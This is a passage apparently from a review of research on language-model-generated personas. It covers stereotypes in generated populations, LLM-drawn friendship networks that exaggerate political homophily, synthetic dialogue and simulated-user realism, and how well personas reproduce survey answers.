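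A synthetic population could therefore include the right number of hawkish liberals, but some of them might make statements that don't match their profiles. Preference-trained models followed the profiles more reliably but produced less varied statements. Liu and colleagues also found less exaggeration in the untypical personas, so an unexpected opinion makes a persona less of a caricature when the model sticks to it.

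### Results on newer models

The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is uneven. Lutz and colleagues repeated the marked-words test on models that included Gemma 3 and the larger OLMo 2, both from 2025. "Resilience" still distinguished descriptions of Black women, and "heritage" those of most non-white groups. Gemma 3 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the smallest OLMo. The AAAI audit ran in 2025 but used models from 2024.

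The other tests used older models. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of AI agents, includes a rerun of CoMPosT on GPT-3.5. The comparison with insiders and outsiders used models from 2023, and the test of unlikely opinions used GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2.

The broadest recent evidence concerns the attributes models combine rather than the words they choose. For *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, and the researchers looked for other attributes that appeared at least twice as often as usual. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged which of these links reinforced a harmful stereotype.

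Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful links. All of them associated non-binary characters with the arts, and 12 associated Jewish characters with finance. More capable models did no better, although Claude Opus scores 99.7% on a standard test of recognising bias. About half of the harmful links that a model produced appeared in only one or two languages, so a test only in English would miss many of them. The panel also judged whether each link is common in reality, but it relied on impressions rather than population figures, so the study doesn't establish which links are exaggerated.

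Some stereotypes change with the model. Cao and colleagues found that gay, lesbian and bisexual personas were concentrated in creative jobs across the 12 models they studied, but the GPT-5 family also gave IT jobs to 26% of bisexual personas, compared with 17% of heterosexual ones. In earlier GPT models, those shares were 8% and 10%.

Specialised software doesn't necessarily reduce stereotyping much. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) compared an ordinary GPT model with Persona-L, a dedicated persona tool. An automatic detector gave their sentences average stereotype probabilities of 34.9% and 33.6%, respectively. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and the detector also flagged some sentences that seemed neutral.

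Developers can also instruct the model to avoid stereotypes. In *StereoTales*, forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations, while encouraging diverse and inclusive characters made little difference.

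## Do friendships drawn by a language model look like real social networks?

To simulate anything that spreads from person to person, such as an infection, a rumour or a political opinion, researchers need a synthetic population that includes relationships. Census data can set the mix of people but doesn't record who is friends with whom, so some researchers give a language model a list of personas and ask which of them would become friends. The resulting networks can have a realistic shape, but most models separate Democrats from Republicans more sharply than real social networks do.

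### Measuring a network

Ten people can form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If 15 of those pairs are friends, the network's density (the share of possible ties that exist) is 15/45, or one third. Large social networks are far less dense, because a person can befriend only a small fraction of a large population.

A person's degree is the number of friends they have. The degree distribution shows how many people have one friend, two friends and so on. In real networks it usually has a long tail, because a few people have far more friends than most.

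Clustering measures how often a person's friends are friends with each other. If someone has four friends, those friends can be paired in six ways. If three of those pairs are friends, the person's clustering coefficient is 3/6 = 0.5. The network's clustering coefficient is the average over everyone in it.

Researchers usually measure connectedness by the share of people in the largest connected component, the biggest group whose members can all reach one another through chains of friends. They also calculate the average number of steps in the shortest chain between two people. Modularity measures how clearly a network divides into communities. It is the share of friendships that fall inside communities, minus the share expected if everyone had the same number of friends but chose them at random.

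None of these measures takes account of who the people are. To measure homophily, researchers compare the ties between groups with what chance would produce:

*H* = (*C* / *E*) / (*P*_cross / *P*)

Here *E* is the number of ties, and *C* is the number of ties between people from different groups. *P* is the number of possible pairs of people, and *P*_cross is the number of those pairs in which the two people are from different groups.

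Suppose the ten people are five Greens and five Blues. Each Green can pair with five Blues, so 25 of the 45 possible pairs, or 55.6%, are cross-party. If the 15 friendships formed at random, about 8.3 of them would cross party lines. If only three do, the observed share is 20% of friendships, and *H* = 20/55.6 = 0.36. A ratio of 1 means party makes no difference, and 0 means complete separation. A ratio above 1 means people prefer the other group, as in a network of heterosexual couples.

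The ratio also accounts for group size. With eight Greens and two Blues, only 16 of the 45 pairs cross party lines, or 35.6%. Three cross-party friendships out of 15 would then give a ratio of 0.56, because fewer cross-party friendships are possible.

### Fifty personas and eight real networks

Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, compared three ways of prompting a model for friendships. They sampled 50 personas from US population statistics, each with only a gender, age, race, religion and party, and generated 30 networks with each method:

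- Global: the model receives the whole list and returns every friendship in the network at once.
- Local: the model plays one persona at a time, sees the other 49 and picks friends. Two personas become friends if either picks the other.
- Sequential: this works like the local method, but the list also shows how many friends each persona already has.

The researchers compared the results with eight real friendship networks of 31 to 70 people. The people in these networks included doctors, prison inmates, members of a karate club, employees of a technology firm and workers at a tailor shop in what is now Zambia.

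They also tested three classical mathematical models. A random graph links each pair of people with the same probability. Preferential attachment gives new ties mostly to people who already have many. A small-world model starts with people in a ring, each tied to their neighbours, and redirects some of those ties at random.

The table shows how far each method's networks were from the real ones. The distance is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged over six measures of structure. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

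| Method | Average distance from real networks |
|---|---|
| Sequential (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.330 |
| Local (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.361 |
| Small-world model | 0.499 |
| Preferential attachment | 0.569 |
| Random graph | 0.619 |
| Global (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 0.890 |

Prompting for one persona at a time beat every classical model, even though the researchers had set the classical models' parameters using the real networks. Drawing the whole network at once gave the worst result, despite giving the model all the information together. The networks it produced had too few ties and often split into disconnected pieces. Showing the model friend counts helped produce the long tail of popular people.

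The result in the table does not hold for every model. Chang and colleagues tested six models and chose GPT-3.5 Turbo for their main results because its networks matched the real ones best. The other five, including the more capable GPT-4o, created far too many friendships. Telling the models how many friends to pick, five on average, reduced the number of friendships to a reasonable level, but some networks were still unrealistic in other ways.

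The real networks also differ widely in density. About 6% of possible friendships existed in the prison, compared with 47% in a group of first-year students, so a generated network can fall well inside that range without resembling any particular community. The generated networks also varied less than the real ones, a form of flattening.

### Too much weight on party, too little on race

Chang and colleagues then calculated the homophily ratio for each attribute. A lower ratio means stronger homophily. For age, they compared the average age gap between friends with the average gap between all pairs. The last two columns come from earlier research on real people.

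| Attribute | Local | Sequential | Americans' confidants, 2004 | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.18 | 0.34 | – | 0.53 (Twitter) |
| Gender | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.04 (MySpace) |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.44 (MySpace) |
| Religion | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.69 (MySpace) |
| Age | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.60 | – |

The 50 personas were 24 Democrats and 26 Republicans, so about 51% of possible friendships would cross party lines. Of the friendships the model drew, about 17% crossed party lines with the sequential method and about 9% with the local method. Applying the Twitter ratio to these personas would give 27%.

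The other five models divided the parties even more sharply. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B produced no cross-party friendships, and their networks split into two separate halves. Real social networks almost always have one connected group that contains nearly everybody.

Party still had by far the strongest effect after the researchers shuffled the attributes among the personas, which removed party's correlations with race and religion. When the model was asked to explain each choice, its reasons mentioned party 86.7% of the time, religion 43.0% and race 12.1%. A model's explanations may not reflect how it really chose, but these agree with the other tests. Adding "Pay attention to all demographics" to the prompt made no significant difference.

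Race and religion seem to have too little influence on the friendships the model generates. Among real Americans' confidants, cross-race ties were a quarter as common as expected by chance, while in the model's networks they were about 80% as common. Chang and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models less likely to use sensitive attributes such as race, but they didn't test this. Part of the gap could also arise because real people mostly meet others in their own neighbourhoods, schools and churches, which are often segregated, whereas each persona could choose from everyone on the list.

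### Invented interests make it worse

Adding interests to the personas slightly increased political homophily rather than reducing it, and party still had the strongest effect on friendships. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each persona's interests in 8 to 12 words, based on the same five attributes.

The interests contained political stereotypes. In a larger set of 1,000 personas, "social justice" was an interest of 62.5% of the Democrats but of only one of the 474 Republicans. "Conservative politics" was an interest of 41.6% of the Republicans and none of the Democrats. Church activities and hunting were also among the Republicans' most common interests. When the researchers removed the demographics and left only the interests, homophily weakened for every attribute but was still strongest for party.

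Chang and colleagues didn't compare these interests with those of real people, and some differences between the parties are real. But a population in which almost no Republican cares about social justice is a caricature, and interests like these mostly restate the party label. A survey of real people's hobbies would be a better source of interests.

### Other cultures, languages and model sizes

In *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026) tested whether the emphasis on political party depends on the prompt. They generated 192 networks with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They set the prompts in the United States, India, Japan or Brazil, and also wrote the American ones in Spanish, Hindi and Japanese.

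Their names for the methods can be confusing, because their "sequential" method is the one Chang and colleagues call "local", in which each persona sees everyone else but no existing friendships. Their own "local" method shows each persona only 12 people chosen at random. A fourth method, "iterative", revises the network over three rounds.

Party had the strongest effect in most combinations of culture and model, except under the global method, in which the model drew the whole network at once. With that method, age had the strongest effect in three of the four cultures. Kilaru and colleagues measured this with the same-group ratio, which compares ties within groups with chance. A higher ratio means more homophily. Under the global method, the ratio was 1.82 for age and 1.61 for party. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because the highest possible ratio depends on the groups. With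 24 Democrats and 26 Republicans, complete separation would give party a ratio of only 2.04. But of the four methods, the global method had the highest ratio for age and the lowest for party, so changing the prompt did shift the emphasis from party to age. The researchers suspect that ages are easier to pick out in a long list, but they didn't test this.

The prompt's language affected how strongly friendships were grouped by religion more than by party. A Hindi prompt raised the same-group ratio for religion to as much as 1.74. The ratio for party stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 in all four languages, which means that 12% to 23% of friendships in this group crossed party lines.

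Kilaru and colleagues ran each combination of settings only twice, so a single high figure, such as the one for religion in Hindi, could be partly due to chance. They also used the same 50 American personas in every country, so the network for Japan consists of Democrats and Republicans, many of them Protestant. The experiment can show that naming a country changes a model's choices, but not whether a model can reproduce Japanese friendships.

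The networks generated by GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, differed from those of the two larger models on 19% to 24% of possible ties, while the larger two models' networks differed from each other on 9% to 10%. Even a 9% to 10% difference is substantial, because most pairs aren't friends in any of the networks. Two networks that each link 10% of all pairs would differ on only 20% of pairs even if they had no friendships in common.

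These networks, too, were closer to real ones than the classical models were, but their clustering was 0.61, compared with 0.45 in real networks, and their modularity was 0.50, compared with 0.38. Political division may contribute to both differences. A network of two equal camps with no ties between them has a modularity of 0.5 when divided into those camps.

### Comparing friends with friends

Chang and colleagues compared the structure of the generated networks with that of real networks, but the data on those real networks don't include members' race, religion or party. They therefore had to use other data to judge the politics of the generated friendships, and they couldn't check both structure and politics against the same real network.

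Twitter is an imperfect substitute for a friendship network because following someone needn't be mutual and isn't the same as being friends. The Twitter data also cover users who followed politicians around the 2012 election, and these users are probably more partisan than most people. If so, the models exaggerate political division by more than the comparison suggests.

The generated networks were also more politically segregated than offline ones. The isolation index, which measures how much more conservative the contacts of conservatives are than those of liberals, was 0.53 for the sequential method and 0.73 for the local one. It was 0.40 on Twitter, 0.30 among people whom Americans trust and 0.24 within families. All the human figures are more than a decade old, and real divisions may have grown since.

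The population was also small. Only four of the 50 personas were Black and two were Asian, so a few choices can noticeably change the results for race. Generating 30 networks doesn't solve this, because all of them use the same 50 personas.

*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. The researchers based 100 personas on respondents to an American election survey who had said how many of their friends and relatives were Democrats or Republicans, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five open models generated 1,000 networks of these personas, and the researchers compared each persona's friends with the respondent's answer.

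Two versions of Llama and the larger of two Qwen models gave Democrats and Republicans too many friends from their own party and too few from the other. Llama 3.1 70B's errors exceeded one point on the five-point scale. Mistral 7B and the smaller Qwen model instead tended to give personas too few Republican friends, even when the personas were Republicans.

Tonin and colleagues also compared the structure of the generated networks with that of 57 real networks. About a third of the generated networks fell within the real range on all five measures. The share was 80% when each prompt offered 50 candidates and 2% when it offered one. For several models, however, the single-candidate prompts came closer to the respondents' real mix of friends. A developer who picked the prompt that produced the most realistic network structure could therefore end up with a less realistic mix of friends.

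An accurate overall level of division can also hide errors. The researchers compared pairs of networks from the same model that had almost the same level of party division. With the smaller Qwen model, the same persona's exposure to a party often differed by about one point between the two networks, even when both had a plausible structure.

The survey is an imperfect standard because it includes relatives, whom people don't choose, and relies on respondents' impressions of other people's politics. But unlike Twitter and the karate club, it covers the same individuals as the personas.

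### What exaggerated division does to a simulation

Suppose a researcher simulates a debate between two equally large parties that start with opposite opinions. In each round, everyone adopts the average opinion of their friends. If a share *c* of each person's friends belongs to the other party, each round multiplies the gap between the parties by 1 − 2*c*. With 27% cross-party friends, as the Twitter ratio implies, 10% of the gap remains after three rounds. With 9%, as in the local method, 55% remains, and with none, as in the networks from GPT-4o, the gap never shrinks.

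The people and the rule of persuasion are the same in all three cases, so the network alone determines whether the society looks polarised. Real persuasion is more complicated, but a researcher who tests a news feed design on a network that is already divided could still blame the feed for the division. Other simulations face the same problem. Chang and colleagues point out that an epidemic could never cross from one half of a split network to the other.

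Experiments with language models confirm that the starting network affects a simulation's outcome. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the homophily of the supplied network significantly changed how polarised a simulated social platform became. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reran an earlier simulation and found that personas who mainly saw the views of like-minded neighbours became more polarised.

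Even the layout of a persona's profile can change who interacts with whom. In a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Ye and colleagues gave 100 personas fixed political positions and presented each profile either as a bulleted list or as prose. Switching the format changed the personas' tendency to interact with like-minded personas by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5, on a scale from 0 (no such tendency) to 1 (complete sorting).

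In the simulated Twitter built by Michailidis and colleagues, deleting partisan statements led to more cross-party ties only when the researchers also deleted them from the private profile that tells the model whom to play. Deleting them only from the short biographies that other users see changed little. The researchers suspect that a model treats every political statement in its profile as an instruction, however little the real respondent cared about the subject, which could help explain the political division. Adding "You love soccer" or "You hate soccer" didn't reduce that division.

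Choosing friends from a list of labels may also encourage models to pair similar people. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), the agents talked freely with no assigned task. What they expressed in the moment predicted which pairs lasted, but how similar their traits were did not.

### Larger networks

In the local and sequential methods, each persona's prompt lists everyone else, so the total amount of text grows with the square of the population. Chang and colleagues needed about 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for 50 personas with the local method. The same method would need about 30 billion for 50,000 personas.

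Showing each of 300 personas only 30 randomly chosen others, to reduce the cost, lowered density and clustering but left homophily about the same. With lists that short, neither persona appears in the other's prompt in about 80% of pairs, so those pairs have no chance to become friends.

Searching is another way to shorten the lists. In *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems are Scalable Graph Generative Models*, Ji, Lei and colleagues (2024) simulated nearly 100,000 people who search for papers, films or posts and respond to them. The software derives ties from this activity, for example between researchers who write a paper together. The process starts from a real network, so the model doesn't invent the whole structure.

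*GRAPHIA* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of real interactions. The model describes the kind of person a user would contact next, and a search program finds matching candidates. The paper reports that the resulting networks were 36% more similar in structure to real ones. Predictions of individual ties improved much less. On one of the three datasets, the top 100 candidates included 37.6% of the people users actually contacted, compared with 36.3% before the training.

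Personas can also choose their own ties in large groups. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Piao and colleagues in which thousands of simulated people formed their own networks and polarisation emerged. Two 2026 studies used smaller groups and compared the ties with data on real people. Michailidis and colleagues simulated 500 people, and Tonin and colleagues simulated only 100 because of the computing required.

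Synthia, the collection of life stories based on Bluesky users, avoids the problem by keeping the users' real ties. Rahimzadeh and colleagues used it to test how much a persona reveals about a person's connections. They trained a program to judge from two life stories whether one user followed the other. Guessing would be right half the time. The program was right 72% of the time for users sampled from across the network, but only 59% within a close-knit community, where most people have similar interests whether or not they follow each other.

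## How are conversations generated from personas, and do they resemble human ones?

A simulation needs conversations between personas as well as a network that determines who talks to whom. Developers also generate conversations between a persona and an AI assistant to train or test the assistant. Most of these conversations make sense and fit the personas' profiles, but the simulated people write more than real people do, and are more polite and more easily satisfied. Models trained on real users' messages usually imitate people more closely.

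### From two profiles to a dialogue

For Persona-Chat, the 2018 dataset, pairs of crowdworkers received profiles and chatted in character. The simplest way to automate this is to give one model both profiles and ask for the whole conversation. Because the model sees both, one speaker may ask about the other's four children before anyone has mentioned them. This can be avoided by using two copies of a model, each with only its own profile and the conversation so far, but neither copy controls where the conversation goes.

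Jandaghi, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Persona-based Conversational Dataset Generation with Large Language Models*, added quality control to the one-model method. They started from Persona-Chat and produced 20,000 conversations, called Synthetic-Persona-Chat, in four steps:

1. A model writes new profile sentences by answering questions such as "What is your job?"
2. A program combines them into profiles of five sentences, rejecting contradictions, and pairs people who have several topics in common.
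3. A model called the generator sees five example conversations and writes several candidates for each pair.
4. A second model, the critic, discards toxic candidates and those that conflict with a profile, then picks the best of the rest. The winners join the pool of examples for the next round.

A conversation *D* counts as faithful if, for every statement π in the two profiles,

P(π | *D*) ≥ P(π)

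In other words, reading the conversation must not make any profile statement less likely. Suppose 5% of speakers are vegetarians. If a speaker whose profile says she is vegetarian praises a steak, the probability that she is one might fall to 1%, and the conversation fails. If she talks only about the weather, the probability stays at 5% and the conversation passes. In practice, the critic judges faithfulness from instructions and examples, without calculating these probabilities.

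After three rounds, people were shown 200 generated conversations, each paired with a human one from Persona-Chat, and tried to identify the synthetic one. They chose correctly in 8.8% of cases and mistook the human conversation for the synthetic one in 35.2%, and the rest were ties. But Persona-Chat is a weak standard for human conversation, because its speakers were acting out invented profiles and often copied their wording. In Persona-Chat, a simple word-matching program found the correct next line 18.7% of the time without the profiles and 36.9% with them. In the generated conversations, the profiles helped much less, raising its success rate from 19.9% to 26.2%.

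The critic also tends to select polished conversations. Jandaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't produce realistic but low-quality conversations, such as interrupted ones.

*SODA* (2022) starts from a social situation instead of two profiles. A model expands a short statement about everyday life into a brief story, then turns the story into a dialogue. For example, it might expand "Ana wants to apologise" into a story in which Ana forgot her sister's birthday, then write their phone call. The story gives the speakers a reason to talk. The method produced more than a million dialogues.

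### Keeping the request and changing the style

A newer approach starts with an existing conversation and rewrites the user's messages. *PersonaFactory* takes 58% of its conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and the rest from two synthetic datasets. The software chooses a persona, and a model rewrites each user message with the persona's typing habits, such as missing capitals, abbreviations or emoji, while keeping the request. A model then writes new assistant replies, and a judge checks that the user's next message still makes sense after each reply. The result is 1.24 million conversations in 85 languages.

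The profiles need to describe how people write. In a test on 800 prompts, an AI judge found the persona's style in 69.2% of rewrites based on full PersonaFactory profiles. With short descriptions like those in Persona Hub, the share was 5.5%, barely above the 3.1% for rewrites without a persona. With the richer profiles, the model preserved the request slightly less often, in 96.1% of cases instead of 99.8%.

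In a small study with 11 responses, raters thought the rewrites were written by humans 59% of the time and could barely tell them from real messages. But a trained classifier could separate the two. The collection also contains more emoji than real users' messages do. Rewriting made the synthetic conversations more varied in style but made the real ones slightly less varied.

### The perfect customer

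Most simulated users don't start from real messages. Suppose a model plays a 58-year-old school counsellor who loves gardening and needs a present for her niece. It might begin: "Hello! As a 58-year-old school counsellor who loves gardening, I'm looking for a thoughtful gift for my niece, who turns 30 on Saturday. She enjoys cooking and my budget is £40. Could you kindly help?" When the assistant suggests a herb-growing kit, it might reply, "What a wonderful idea, thank you so much! I'll order it today." A real user might type "gift for niece 30th" and answer the suggestions with "too expensive".

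This example is invented, but Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, measured the same faults. They collected 2,124 conversations in which 146 people asked AI assistants for help with travel, recipes, gifts or learning a skill. They compared these with 1,856 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT models played the users. The last four rows of the table show shares of conversations.

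| Measure | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| User messages per conversation | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Tokens per user message | 37 | 178 |
| Polite tone | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Only positive feedback | 25.1% | 99.6% |
| No feedback | 71.7% | 0.3% |
| Promise to follow the advice | 13.6% | 95.6% |

GPT-4o classified the tone, feedback and promises, and people who checked a sample agreed with at least 97% of its labels for each. The two groups had different sets of tasks and assistants, but those differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The groups were similar in that both usually asked for an overall plan before discussing details.

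Giving a model a persona can make its conversations even less like human ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,000 real chatbot conversations with ones in which simulated users attempted the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 when told only to be "a human user", and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task, such as an adult recently diagnosed with diabetes. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 also wrote more with such a persona. In all three models, the persona made the pattern of personal disclosures less like that of real users. The models may treat each detail in a profile as something to mention.

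Newer models don't have every fault. With the generic instruction, GPT-5.2 made language errors about as often as real users did.

### Predicting one person's next message

Another possible test of a simulated user is whether it writes what a particular person wrote. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine models the start of 2,000 WildChat conversations and asked for the user's next message. The researchers tried 46 prompts and compared the results with the real messages on 21 measures, including length, punctuation and sentiment.

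The match was weak, but 12 people who attempted the same task did better only on sentence structure, not on vocabulary, meaning or style. A model that fails this test may therefore still write like a person, even if it doesn't write like the particular person it was compared with.

The models were clearly worse than people at stopping at the right point. They continued between 87.1% and 98.6% of the conversations. All nine predicted the endings less accurately than random guessing, whereas the human participants did better than random guessing.

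### UserLM: training a model to be the user

A chatbot normally learns to write the assistant's side of a conversation. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model called UserLM to write the user's side, using 343,951 WildChat conversations. GPT-4o first summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, without giving the details. UserLM then learned to predict each user message from this summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a special marker where the user had left.

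The table compares the larger version of UserLM (eight billion parameters) with two assistants instructed to act as users. Higher is better in every row except the second.

| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% | 66.1% |
| Overlap with the wording of the summary | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 9.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% | 0.04% |
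| Ending at the right point (100 is perfect) | – | 63.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 |
| Staying in the user's role | – | 94.0% | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| Sticking to the original request | – | 94.7% | 71.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4o is a better assistant than GPT-4o-mini, but it did worse in the last three rows. This makes sense because playing a user requires different behaviour from being an assistant. Developers train assistants to give complete, clear answers and to adapt when the conversation changes direction. Users often reveal what they want bit by bit, insist on it and leave once they have it.

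A model trained as an assistant can slip back into that role when it plays the user. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, supplied an answer in 61% of these tests, although it was supposed to be the one who needed help. Naous and colleagues also got better results when they trained UserLM from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

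The pattern seems to persist in newer models. According to *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), GPT-5 and the very large Qwen3.5-397B imitated users little better than a Qwen model with eight billion parameters. But when Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators, they found that more capable GPT models tended to resemble real users more closely. In other model families, capability did not reliably predict resemblance.

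Training on real conversations has limits too. In Liu and colleagues' tests, UserLM was closest to real users on five of seven measures, but its vocabulary was much less varied than theirs. The comparison favoured UserLM, because some of the test conversations came from WildChat and the software rejected any UserLM message shorter than 3 words or longer than 25. In the customer-service tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, UserLM resembled real people less than many prompted assistants did. It had learned from people chatting with ChatGPT, who may behave differently from customers changing a flight.

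### Drifting out of character

A model may start a conversation in character and gradually lose the persona. One way to detect this is to check each line against the profile. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an AI judge reads only a single line and the speaker's background and decides whether they conflict.

*SPASM* (2026) measures change over time by asking a persona the same questions before and during a conversation, covering its concerns, emotions and motivation. The software converts the answers into embeddings and calculates

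drift = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*₀)

where *e*₀ is the embedding of the first answer and *e*ₜ that of a later one. The drift is zero if the two embeddings point in the same direction. Some drift is reasonable, since a customer who was worried about a missing parcel should feel better once it turns up.

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations of more than 100 rounds, where a round is a user's message and a reply. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

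As the conversations grew longer, the models used less of the character's knowledge and style. Their answers to a personality test moved from the character's towards those the same model gave without a persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished the characters from the default model had fallen by 41%. The loss was greater when users asked for practical help, such as a recipe, than when they interviewed the character. Larger models lost less but still drifted.

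All the conversations fitted within the models' input limits, so the profiles remained in the input throughout. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a profile's influence weakens as other text accumulates. If so, a synthetic population could become more uniform during long conversations, as different personas drift towards the same default behaviour.

Few real conversations with chatbots last 100 rounds, and these models were assistants playing famous characters, not simulated users. But drift can begin much earlier when two models talk to each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found significant drift within eight rounds in LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023.

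### Consistent but not human

Preventing drift doesn't make a conversation realistic. The counsellor who recites her profile would pass a line-by-line check for contradictions, but real people spend much of a conversation saying things that neither confirm nor contradict any description of them.

*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) compared consistency with realism using chats between a telecoms company and its customers. GPT-4o-mini wrote a role description for each customer from the real chat, then simulated new chats from the descriptions. An AI judge gave the simulated customers 4.98 out of 5 for coherence and 4.82 for following their descriptions. The real customers scored 4.52 and 4.15, even though the descriptions summarised what they had said. The judge was also GPT-4o-mini, so it may have been biased towards its own writing.

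Sixteen volunteers saw it differently. They compared pairs of conversations without knowing which were real, and ranked GPT-4o-mini the least realistic of the five sources. The volunteers struggled to tell real conversations from those of a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters, which the researchers had trained on 87,677 of the company's chats. This model scored 4.12 for following the customer descriptions, almost the same as the real customers.

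A trained classifier still distinguished Qwen's conversations from real ones with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Each conversation can seem plausible to a reader even if thousands of them share patterns that real ones lack. Qwen also wrote the company adviser's messages in these conversations, which gave the classifier more generated text to use. When Qwen wrote only a single customer message within a real conversation, accuracy fell to 77.9%.

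## Do personas answer surveys as real populations do?

Surveys allow a stricter test than conversations, because the real population's answers are often on record. Personas can come close to the overall result on familiar political questions, but they do worse on subgroups, the spread of opinion and the links between opinions. Their answers can also change with the layout of the prompt.

### The case for simulated respondents

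Argyle and colleagues made the original case. Researchers already knew that language models absorb biases from their training text, and usually treated this as a single flaw. Argyle and colleagues argued that a model contains many biases, and that describing a person's background can bring out the ones typical of that group. They called the result algorithmic fidelity, which is the degree to which the links between ideas, attitudes and backgrounds in a model match those in real groups. They proposed four criteria:

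- People can't tell the model's answers from human ones.
- People can infer the persona's background from its answers.
- The answers follow naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

They tested GPT-3 in three studies. In the first, personas based on real survey respondents each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 people judged a mixture of human and generated lists. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's politics correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of the generated ones, compared with 33% for random guessing.

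The second study simulated votes in three presidential elections, using personas based on respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. The correlations in the table are between the personas' votes and those of the matching respondents.

| Election | Republican share, respondents | Republican share, GPT-3 | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, independents |
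|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The profiles included each respondent's party and ideology, which makes the high correlations less impressive. GPT-3 matched 97% of strong partisans' votes, but a rule that everyone votes for their own party would probably have done about as well. That rule can't predict how independents vote, and in 2020 GPT-3 matched only 53% of their votes.

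The third study gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to 11 questions and had it predict the twelfth. The associations between answers were about as strong as in the human data. The average difference in Cramér's V was −0.026, though positive and negative differences can cancel in that average.

Argyle and colleagues concluded that once researchers have established a model's fidelity on a topic, they can use it to test question wordings and plan studies before recruiting anyone. Their first study cost $29 to run on GPT-3.

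A later position paper, *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), defines such simulations as a way to generate "accurate and verifiable data" that researchers can use like data from human subjects. It argues that researchers could develop simulations that meet this demanding standard, which is a weaker claim than saying that today's personas already meet it.

Some of the best evidence for this optimism comes from experiments rather than polls. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative size of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. But a model can predict which of two messages will persuade more people without being able to estimate how many people agree with either.

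### Right on average, wrong about the groups

A simulation can match a population's overall opinion while badly misrepresenting every group within it. Suppose half a country is conservative and half is liberal, and 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals support a new dam. Total support is 50%. If a model gives the most likely answer for each persona, which is the best possible guess about that individual, every conservative will support the dam and every liberal will oppose it. Total support is still 50%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 100.

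In some simulations, researchers ask the model for this kind of guess. For *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) instructed models to give each persona's most likely response. The report's publisher, Verasight, sells surveys of real people and so would benefit commercially if synthetic ones performed poorly. Verasight surveyed 1,500 American adults in June 2025 and built a persona from each respondent's demographics and politics.

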